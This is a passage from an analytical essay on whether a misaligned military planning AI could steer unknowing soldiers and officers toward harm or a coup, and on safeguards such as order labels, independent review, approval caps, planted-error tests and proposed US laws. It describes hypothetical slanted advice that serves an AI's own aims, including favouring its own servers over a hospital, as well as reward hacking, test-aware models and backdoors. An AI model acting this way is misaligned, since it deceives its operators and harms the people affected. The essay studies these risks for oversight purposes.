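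The main objection to the premise about cooperation is that a coup can succeed with a small minority. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. If a tenth of the army occupies the important buildings and announces over the radio that it has won, the rest may go along because each unit thinks the others already have, even if most of them privately support the old government.

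If only a tenth of a force of 500,000 takes part, that is still 50,000 people, and the other 450,000 have to stand aside. The premise that many people must cooperate therefore holds, but it covers both active and passive cooperation. A misaligned system would need to mislead fewer people into acting than the argument first suggests. However, the passive majority must also believe that somebody has won, and they cannot believe this of a machine whose role is secret.

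### What soldiers would refuse

"Directed by a machine" can mean that software proposed an order for officers who wanted its help. Soldiers who learned that might ask a question, but probably very few would refuse the order. The phrase can also mean that the software is pursuing aims no officer shares. Almost any soldier or major would refuse to take part in that.

A crew that reads "proposed by software" on an order learns only that officers had a machine's help. The crew could learn that the machine has aims of its own only if somebody had already discovered the misalignment, and by then the army would presumably have switched the system off. So the premise is convincing for crews that know the system is misaligned, which a label cannot tell them, but doubtful for crews that know only that software proposed the order.

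Soldiers also refuse orders because of what the orders require, whoever proposed them. During the My Lai massacre, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw the killing from the air, landed several times to help the villagers and challenged Lieutenant Calley's orders, as War on the Rocks recounts. But many of the soldiers on the ground fired even though they could see the villagers too, so soldiers who can see that an order is wrong may still obey it.

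#### Refusals in South Korea in 2024

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and troops went to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said the defence minister told him to drag the lawmakers out. According to the Bangkok Post's *Korean special forces chief defied order to seize lawmakers*, Kwak thought the order was clearly illegal, expected that his troops would have to answer for it later, and told them not to enter the building.

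Others held back too. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes how Yoon phoned Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, and ordered him to help with arrests. Hong did not comply because the order made no sense. A lieutenant colonel who had orders to remove lawmakers and disperse the crowd responded passively, and the soldiers fired no shots at citizens. By one in the morning, the Assembly had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the soldiers backed down when legislators told them about the vote. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers as crucial to the outcome.

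None of these people needed to know who first thought of the arrests. A personal call from the president is about as strong an endorsement as an order can have, and Hong still did not act on it. Self-interest may explain some of the restraint. A lawmaker said that troops were deliberately moving slowly, and Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggested that they may have remembered the prosecutions after earlier coups. Fear of prosecution does not depend on where an order originated either.

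The evidence has some weaknesses. Kwak had an obvious interest in stressing his refusal. He later testified that Yoon himself had told him to break down the doors, while Yoon's lawyers denied that the president had ever spoken of arresting lawmakers or dragging them out, according to The Korea Times (2024). Kwak's troops stopped short of seizing lawmakers, but they had obeyed the orders to go to the Assembly, and Kwak apologised for following the martial law decree.

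Armies elsewhere have carried out coups, so plenty of soldiers have obeyed orders like the ones Kwak refused. Soldiers who would overthrow a government for a popular general might still refuse to do it for a machine. Invented figures for 100 soldiers show when hiding the machine's aims would matter most:

| Order | Refusals if the machine's aims stay hidden | Refusals if the soldiers know them |
|---|---|---|
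| A routine delivery | 0 | 90 |
| Arrest the legislature, in an army loyal to the constitution | 80 | 98 |
| Arrest the legislature, in an army used to coups | 10 | 80 |

In the loyal army, secrecy prevents 18 of 98 refusals, and the remaining 80 should be enough to stop the arrests. In the army used to coups, secrecy prevents 70 of 80 refusals. The premise about refusal is therefore weakest in the countries that Davidson considers hardest to overthrow by military coup, and stronger where soldiers already accept that a general may take power.

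### Whether officers would approve extraordinary acts

The best support for the premise that officers relay recommendations without evaluating them is the Israeli officers' account of approving names after a check that could hardly ever lead to refusal. The pressure to give such approvals tends to grow during a war. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared targets and starts demanding new ones. The article also describes research at the Wharton business school, which found that people using chatbots relied on the machine's judgment even when they knew it was wrong.

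Officers may not notice this change in themselves. An essay in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, argues that the American military has unrealistic assumptions about how people will think alongside advanced AI. It predicts that decision-makers will feel uncomfortable when their actions do not match their beliefs, and will sometimes deal with that discomfort dishonestly. For example, an officer who believes in careful review but has no time for it may come to regard a glance at the screen as a review.

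However, all of this concerns work that officers do every day. A major who signs the eleventh artillery target of the morning without reading it has seen hundreds of similar entries, and the form, the staff and the battery are all ready for it. There would be no form for a recommendation to arrest the legislature, and the major would almost certainly stop and ask what was going on. Kahn and colleagues point out that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. Experiments on identifying aircraft cannot show how officers would treat a proposal to overthrow their government.

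Stanislav Petrov's case is poor evidence that an average officer would look harder at a computer's warning when the consequences are enormous. Petrov was on duty in 1983 when a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. He correctly decided that the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors. Keating presents him as the kind of person people have in mind when they want a human involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, but Petrov is famous partly because his decision was risky and unusual.

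Officers are probably more careful about extraordinary acts, but the case of the Chinese ship suggests that the extra care can come very late. Boarding a foreign vessel over nuclear components is hardly routine, yet aircraft had taken off before officials examined the report closely. However, the boarding fitted a familiar military purpose, which arresting a parliament does not.

### How long the origin would stay hidden

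The gun-battery example and the Chinese ship report already support the premise about hidden origin for everyday orders. Chatbots also make writing style a weaker clue to who wrote a text. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on how language models make people's thinking more alike, told Defense One that the models' uniform style "washes away signals about who the author is".

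But soldiers can sometimes judge an order without knowing its origin if they can see what they are about to do. A soldier at the door of a parliament, unlike the gunner, can see the lawmakers, hear them explain the vote and read the news on a phone. In South Korea this was enough for many people to slow down or stop.

An extraordinary order also makes people ask who is behind it. After Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law, whether he had personally ordered the lawmakers' removal became central to whether treason charges applied. A general who received such an order would want to hear it from someone with the authority to give it. If the minister replied that the planning staff had recommended it, the general would ask which officer, and then why. The AI's role could remain hidden if a minister or president had already adopted the plan, but then a human leader would be knowingly ordering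 a coup.

### Slanted advice and the people who might notice it

The premise about slanted recommendations has the least direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. This makes a hidden aim harder to rule out but does not show that any military system has one.

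The way armies buy and use AI gives the premise some support. Officers who see a model's recommendations usually know little about how it was trained, and the developers who trained it may not see what it recommends. Anthropic had not established that its model could reliably compile target lists, according to Defense One, and its officials learned only afterwards that the military had used it to plan the January raid into Venezuela. If the model had favoured some kinds of target for a bad reason, neither the officers nor Anthropic could easily have found out.

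An AI's recommendations can be slanted even if it has no ambitions. If a company trains a targeting model partly on whether officers accept its suggestions, the model might learn to favour buildings that look convincing in a file over buildings that really are command posts. That would be misaligned, because the officers wanted correct targets. They might even be pleased that they rarely had to reject a suggestion.

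The army's other information can expose slanted advice, which weakens the argument. Troops may enter the building and find a clinic. A neighbouring headquarters may have its own intelligence about the road, and a medical officer may object that the plan leaves the wounded without transport. The ship report failed this kind of check. A single mistake can pass as bad luck, but advice that serves a lasting aim has to be slanted the same way repeatedly, which gives people who compare the results more evidence of the slant.

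This protection depends on how independent the other sources are. American staffs use several companies' models, and a hidden aim in one would not necessarily appear in the others. But the paper Dehghani co-wrote found that widespread use of language models can make people's reasoning more alike and displace other ways of thinking, so two headquarters may miss the same slant. Slanted supply plans are easier to catch than slanted target lists because a unit that runs out of fuel will report it the same day.

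### A generator and a parliament

Imagine that the brigade from the gun-battery example has one spare generator, and that its planning software is slightly misaligned and gives too much weight to keeping its own servers running. A field hospital and a computer site both need power. The software recommends the computer site and gives a sensible reason, that the brigade plans its supplies and tracks its units from there. A logistics officer approves the delivery along with forty others. Two drivers receive an order with a location and a time, and deliver the generator. That night the hospital's old generator fails and a patient on a ventilator dies.

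The argument works well here. The officer had no reason to question one delivery among forty-one, and the drivers cannot see the software's role. The order seems lawful to them, and nothing about a generator would trouble anyone's conscience. If they knew what the software was doing, they would probably refuse or at least telephone the hospital. No later step requires persuading anyone to do something shocking.

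The argument is weakest on whether the slant would go undetected for long. The hospital's commander would complain, and an inquiry would find the delivery list, but it might reasonably conclude that the officer had made a hard choice between two units and chosen badly. To discover the slant, someone would have to compare many such choices and notice that they kept favoring the computer site.

If the same software recommended arresting the legislature, the recommendation would fail at almost every step. The logistics officer would report the system as broken. If the officer passed the recommendation on, the major would ask which general wanted it and find that none did. If a general did issue the order, the software's hidden role would be a minor part of what was wrong with it. The soldiers would know what the order meant as soon as they read it, and the lawmakers would be there to argue with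 them.

The argument is strongest for orders whose wrongness depends on a fact that only people higher up can check. Shelling a clinic may kill more people than arresting a parliament would, but a crew that cannot see the clinic has more trouble telling that its order is wrong than soldiers who can see the lawmakers they are arresting.

### What a takeover would need in addition

A defender of the argument might reply that a system need never recommend anything shocking, because many routine orders could together cause serious harm. But each additional order increases the risk of discovery. Suppose each harmful order has a 1 per cent chance of leading somebody to trace the problem to the software. The chance that nobody has traced it falls to about 13 per cent after 200 orders and below 1 per cent after 500.

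That calculation assumes each order carries an independent chance of discovery, which may be too optimistic. Staff who dismissed one odd recommendation as a glitch may dismiss the next one for the same reason. But once somebody finds the cause of one bad order, investigators can review all the earlier ones.

Even a long run of undiscovered orders would not put the machine in power. On Singh's account, the army and the public have to believe that a new authority has won. Coup leaders create that belief by announcing that they have won, and sometimes by telling a room full of generals that everyone has agreed and waiting for an objection. A misaligned system would need a human leader to do this. That leader would either know about the machine or have adopted its plan as their own, and in both cases would knowingly be attempting a coup. The people around the leader would also see far more than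 a gun crew does. A takeover therefore needs some willing participants near the top, and the five premises do not establish that there would be any.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower way for humans to lose power, without a coup. Politicians and officials keep their posts and people still vote, but leaders rely on AI for advice until the important decisions have little to do with what citizens want. Orders like the one about the generator fit this account much better than mass arrests do. But in their account, competition between states and companies is enough to push humans aside, even without a misaligned system that has a plan. Evidence for their account is therefore not evidence that any system is using soldiers for its own purposes.

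*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to armed forces. As AI becomes faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, leaders may decide it is irresponsible not to use it. Operations may then become too complex for people to oversee. One proposal is for each country to insist that its rivals keep humans in control of their forces, because that may make everyone safer.

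*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), one reply to such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks fairly safe for now, since AI has kept improving quickly. But officers may not give up decisions as quickly as the systems improve, especially after a public failure like the Minab strike.

Replacing soldiers with machines would remove the obstacle more directly. It would also make this argument largely unnecessary, because a government with enough obedient robots has fewer people to mislead. Keating reports that in autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the deployment of drones and AI. Unknowing soldiers are therefore mainly a concern for the years after staffs come to depend on AI and before armies stop depending on people.

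### When a person manipulates the system

Even without a misaligned AI, a spy, a company insider or an ambitious politician could slant the advice an officer receives by altering the system to serve their own aims. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried publicly about a rogue developer who might "poison the model", Defense One reported. He was explaining the Pentagon's objections to Anthropic during a dispute with the company, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but the same danger exists with any supplier.

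*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the same threat to automated forces, which an attacker might capture through political subversion, hidden instructions or a cyber-attack. It adds that a cyber-attack could especially appeal to an enemy because it can transfer control of the weapons as well as disable them. An attacker would gain less from capturing a planning system than from capturing drones, since officers could still reject the system's advice.

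The gun crew would be equally unaware whether the AI was misaligned or a person was manipulating it, but a takeover is easier to imagine with a human manipulator. The AI would not need aims of its own to give slanted advice, and we already know that people want power. The manipulator can also act as a public leader, which a secretly misaligned AI would lack, and can recruit allies, make promises and threaten opponents. Because it involves people, a human plot also leaves more evidence for investigators, such as accomplices, messages and a record of who had access to the model. A system that became misaligned during training might leave none of these.

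The two dangers call for partly different defences. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself makes the request. If the training works, this restores some of the resistance that human soldiers used to provide and would obstruct a president or an executive who wanted the model's help. But the refusal depends on the model having the values its developers intended, so it does not protect against a model that lacks them.

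A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that using AI to seize power would also make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the coup leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other humans to control it at the same time. This is plausible, since a coup leader has good reason to exclude the independent staffs and difficult colleagues who might have noticed that the AI's advice was slanted.

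## Ways to keep the machine's part and the human check visible

The gun crew in the earlier example do not know that software identified the building as a command post, or that the only person who looked at the evidence watched two video clips. If the order were labelled "proposed by software", they would learn about the software but not about the clips. Most proposals for keeping people informed address only one of these gaps.

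### Labels on orders and reports

An army could mark any order or report whose main content came from a machine. This would help when officers do not mention the machine because the form has no place for it, or because they do not know one was involved. The software could attach the mark automatically so that analysts would not have to remember to do it.

The report on the Chinese ship is the best argument for labels. A label reading "cargo identified by chatbot" would have given officials a reason to check the manifest before any aircraft took off. It would also have stood out, since chatbot reports of nuclear cargo are presumably rare.

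An "AI-assisted" label might not help crews decide which strike orders to query. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If every AI-assisted order had carried the label, crews would have seen it on nearly every strike order. Suppose a battery receives 100 orders and has time to query ten. If ten carry the label, the battery can start with those, but if 97 do, the label doesn't help it choose.

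People also get used to warnings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and made the alerts more prominent, but drivers could still ignore some of the new safety features. Regulators opened another investigation four months later.

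A label can also lead people to reject good advice. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when the person who disclosed using AI said a human had reviewed the output. A crew that hesitates at every label will delay well-founded strikes as well as mistaken ones. Officers should not be able to remove the label, because those who expect this reaction have a motive to do so.

A label also doesn't show whether anyone checked the target. It would read the same whether a major studied the order for an hour or signed it unread. A more useful entry would show which part came from the machine and how good the evidence was, for example "building type inferred by software, 78 per cent; newest image nine days old". A battery commander who read that could ask for a drone. Such an entry might also cause fewer needless refusals than a bare label, since the Israeli personnel in *Black Box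 Warfare* were less averse to the system when they had more detail about the target.

### Statements of what the officer checked

The officer could also state which evidence he or she checked, how old it was, what else the building might be, and what nobody had looked into. This would counter rubber-stamping and the tendency of each reviewer to assume that somebody else did the work. Hamre's testimony suggests that such a statement might have prevented the Belgrade embassy bombing.

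The form needs fields for facts, such as the date of the newest image, which an officer cannot honestly enter without finding it in the file. An investigator can later compare the entry with the file. An officer can tick a box marked "I have reviewed this target" without opening the file. Such a box would probably achieve little, since displaying "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference in Skitka's follow-up experiment.

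Busy officers will still paste in sentences from the day before. Logs would expose some of this if they recorded which files an officer opened and for how long. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep readable logs and a readable record of the system's reasoning. They also want it to name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Investigators could then find that person easily, but being named would not give him or her more time or evidence. Without those, the named person could become the crumple zone Elish describes.

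The system's written reasoning may also be unreliable, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that omits what actually produced its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require suppliers to provide faithful reasoning and to state how far their systems can be interpreted. Even a faithful explanation would not show whether an officer had read it.

### A second reviewer who starts from the raw evidence

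A second reviewer is most useful if they form a view before seeing the system's answer. In the gun-battery example, this reviewer would receive the video clips, the radio intercepts and a new satellite image, without the system's flag, and would say what the building was. If the reviewer said "probably a clinic", somebody would have to resolve the conflict before the fire plan went out. This method is meant to counter automation bias and to prevent several approvals from resting on one machine output.

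The evidence for it is indirect. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiment, but that student could also see the aid's instructions. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had learned about the building separately from the target file, which is encouraging but only one case. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, raises a related concern in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check each other's work. An AI may consider the same factors, he says, but it is almost impossible to understand how it decided.

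Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. This would take a lot of staff time, and would add little if the reviewers at every stage read the same summary. Reviewers need raw evidence, meaning images and intercepts rather than database entries. The official database entry for the Minab school was wrong, and a reviewer who started from it would have repeated the mistake.

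A headquarters that cannot do this for every target could do it for strikes with high expected civilian harm or old imagery, and for a random sample of the rest. The random sample is useful because some of the system's errors will be in files that look sound.

### Limits on approvals

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for limiting the speed and scale of military systems to what the people using them can mentally handle. In a June letter to the armed services committees, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, asked Congress to require enough time and information for genuine judgment. A cap on how many targets one person may approve would express these principles as a numerical limit.

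The right number depends on what each approval involves. The table uses the early pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, with invented times per target:

| Work done on each target | Time per target | Staff time for 340 targets | Most that one person could approve in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at the flag | 20 seconds | 2 hours | 1,800 |
| A written statement of what the officer checked | 3 minutes | 17 hours | 200 |
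| The statement, plus independent review of one target in ten | 6 minutes on average | 34 hours | 100 |
| Independent review of every target | 30 minutes | 170 hours | 20 |

Seventeen qualified people could independently review all 340 targets if they did nothing else. One headquarters might find it hard to spare that many, but they would be a small share of the people involved in a war.

A cap gives analysts time but does not ensure that they use it. An analyst could confirm all twenty flags in the first ten minutes of the shift. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name probably had time to spare too. A commander could also evade the cap by giving approval rights to people who cannot read a satellite image.

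The main drawback is fewer strikes. Some targets will move before anyone approves them, and air defence crews with seconds to react would need an exemption. People disagree about how much the lost strikes matter. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, the last hundred targets of the day may be worth little, and a cap would make commanders decide which targets they need.

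### Training and qualification

The Patriot crews in 2003 did not know how their system tended to go wrong, and better training could have taught them. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recommends formal examinations for people who operate decision-support systems in lethal operations. It also recommends that units requalify regularly and appoint an officer to record AI errors and misuse, much as safety officers record accidents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the commanders who rely on the systems' output and the technical staff who maintain them.

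The evidence that training works is modest. Explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced only one of the two kinds of error, and it is unclear whether education explains the West Point cadets' better results.

People who know a system's limits can also become complacent. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote an email from Jon McNeill, who was then Tesla's president and almost certainly didn't need a course on what Autopilot was for. He tested it in the weeks before the 2016 crash and became so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails or calls, which he admitted was "not a recommended use".

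Repeated certification, which CSET proposes, fits this problem better than a single course, because complacency can grow with use and suppliers keep changing the software. CSET also advises commanders to decide in advance when and where their staff may use a system. A commander who knew the software worked well in open country but poorly in towns could forbid its use in towns, which may prevent more errors than asking every analyst to be careful there.

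Training takes people away from targeting, a profession that is already short-staffed if Shanahan's account is right. It also does little for a gun crew, who cannot apply knowledge of satellite images to a bearing and an elevation.

### A protected right to ask

A written rule could give subordinates the right to ask what an order is based on. They can already ask if time allows, but may be afraid to. The rule could establish that asking is not disobedience, that nobody may hold it against them, and that the order stands until someone withdraws it.

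The gun crew would need to ask only who identified the building and when anyone last looked at it. They should be able to ask a duty officer who can open the file, because the major may know no more than they do. The duty officer would record the questions and answers so that a later inquiry could see whether the crew had raised a doubt.

No experiment appears to have tested such a right. The artillery has a partial precedent, in that anyone in a US Army battery can call "check firing" in an emergency and stop the guns. But that rule is for dangers the crew can see, such as a gun pointing the wrong way.

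Answering crews' questions need not take much time. If crews queried one order in twenty and each answer took ten minutes, 340 orders would lead to 17 questions and about three hours of work. Delay at the wrong moment could still kill people on the crew's own side, so the right to ask could not apply to orders for immediate fire. It would also be useless to soldiers who never think to ask, so it works best alongside a label that gives them something to ask about.

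### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Armies can find out how often reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airports already do this with software that adds images of guns or bombs to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. In a training exercise, organisers could mix 60 recommendations they know are wrong, such as clinics flagged as command posts, with 540 sound ones.

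Suppose the reviewers approve 12 of the 60 errors. Their estimated miss rate is 12 ÷ 60, or 20 per cent. Because 60 errors is a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 12 to 32 per cent.

If reviewers approve none of the 60 errors, their estimated miss rate is zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. Reviewers who miss 5 per cent of errors have a 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or about 4.6 per cent, of catching all 60. A much higher miss rate would make a perfect score very unlikely.

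| Planted errors approved, of 60 | Estimated miss rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | up to about 5% |
| 6 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| 12 | 20% | 12% to 32% |

If a unit approved 12 planted errors before a training course and six afterwards, the uncertainty ranges for the two results would overlap, and the drop could easily be due to chance. The organisers would need about 200 planted errors in each exercise to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate from 20 to 10 per cent. They would need more if a few careless reviewers accounted for most of the approvals.

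The organisers must also count how many sound recommendations the reviewers reject, because a staff that rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. A staff that approved 12 of the 60 bad recommendations and 108 of the 540 sound ones would approve 20 per cent of each, which is no better than choosing at random. If it approved the same 12 bad recommendations but 513 of the sound ones, or 95 per cent, it would be telling good from bad quite well.

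#### Why the results may not carry over to combat

Reviewers in an exercise may look harder than they would in the third week of a war because they expect traps, or less hard because nobody will die if they are wrong. In this exercise, one recommendation in ten is bad. If the real system is wrong once in 200 recommendations, reviewers will get used to finding nothing and will probably miss more of the errors.

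The organisers can also only plant errors that they have thought of and can recognise, so reviewers could catch every planted clinic and still miss a slant that nobody had imagined. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn about models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but act against their operators under a particular condition.

The miss rate is also not enough to predict the number of wrong strikes, which depends on how often the system is wrong. Reviewers who miss 20 per cent of errors will approve 20 wrong targets in 1,000 recommendations if the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only two if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Planting errors during real operations would give a more realistic miss rate, but a planted target could become a real strike if someone failed to withdraw it in time. Airport screening tests do not carry this risk because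 the planted bombs do not exist.

### Changes to Maven after the Minab strike

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US military was modifying its AI targeting after the Minab school strike. According to Keating, Palantir responded with upgrades designed to make Maven recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The upgrades are aimed at a real weakness and take none of the officers' time.

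The upgrade could also reduce human checking. Some Central Command staff had wrongly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the strike, and more of them may now rely on it to do so. Suppose 100 targets rest on outdated intelligence and officers working alone would catch half of them:

| | Outdated targets that get through |
|---|---|
| Officers check, no upgrade | 50 |
| Upgrade catches 90, officers still check the rest | 5 |
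| Upgrade catches 90, officers stop checking | 10 |
| Upgrade catches 40, officers stop checking | 60 |

A good automatic check is worth having even if it makes people lazier, but a mediocre one could leave the headquarters worse off. There appear to be no public figures on how many outdated entries the new version catches.

A human check won't help if officers override what it finds, as CNN's sources said officials did with warnings before the Minab strike. Officers might hesitate if they had to write a reason for each override and a superior would see it, but the launch crew would still not know how old the intelligence was.

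### Existing rules and proposed laws

No published US military rule appears to require officers to disclose that AI proposed the content of an order. The intelligence agencies' analytic standards come closer, because they require analysts to describe the quality of the sources, data and methods behind their reports. An analyst following those standards would arguably have had to mention the chatbot in the report on the Chinese ship.

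International texts deal mainly with training and weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and its training clause does not cover crews who only receive the resulting order. The draft text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons also addresses automation bias, but the group's subject is weapons, so a planning system that needs an officer's approval falls within its scope only marginally, if at all.

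Proposals in the US Congress go further. A section of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. The new policies would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability, among other things. This would close much of the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified. Another section would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI to plan missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight", but thought it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved.

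Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, is more specific. It would classify target recommendation for lethal operations as a high-consequence use of AI. Before deployment, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed realistic testing and a legal review, documented known failures, trained users and set up logs that investigators could use. The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying each category of application, and identify the accountable decision-makers and operators. The notice would not show a gunner whether anyone had checked a particular building.

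Pressure for legislation grew in the autumn. Feldstein was one of five witnesses in September when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on gaps in the rules for military AI. In October, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to put safeguards in the 2027 defence bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what legislators should ask the Pentagon about how it uses AI in targeting and how it protects civilians.
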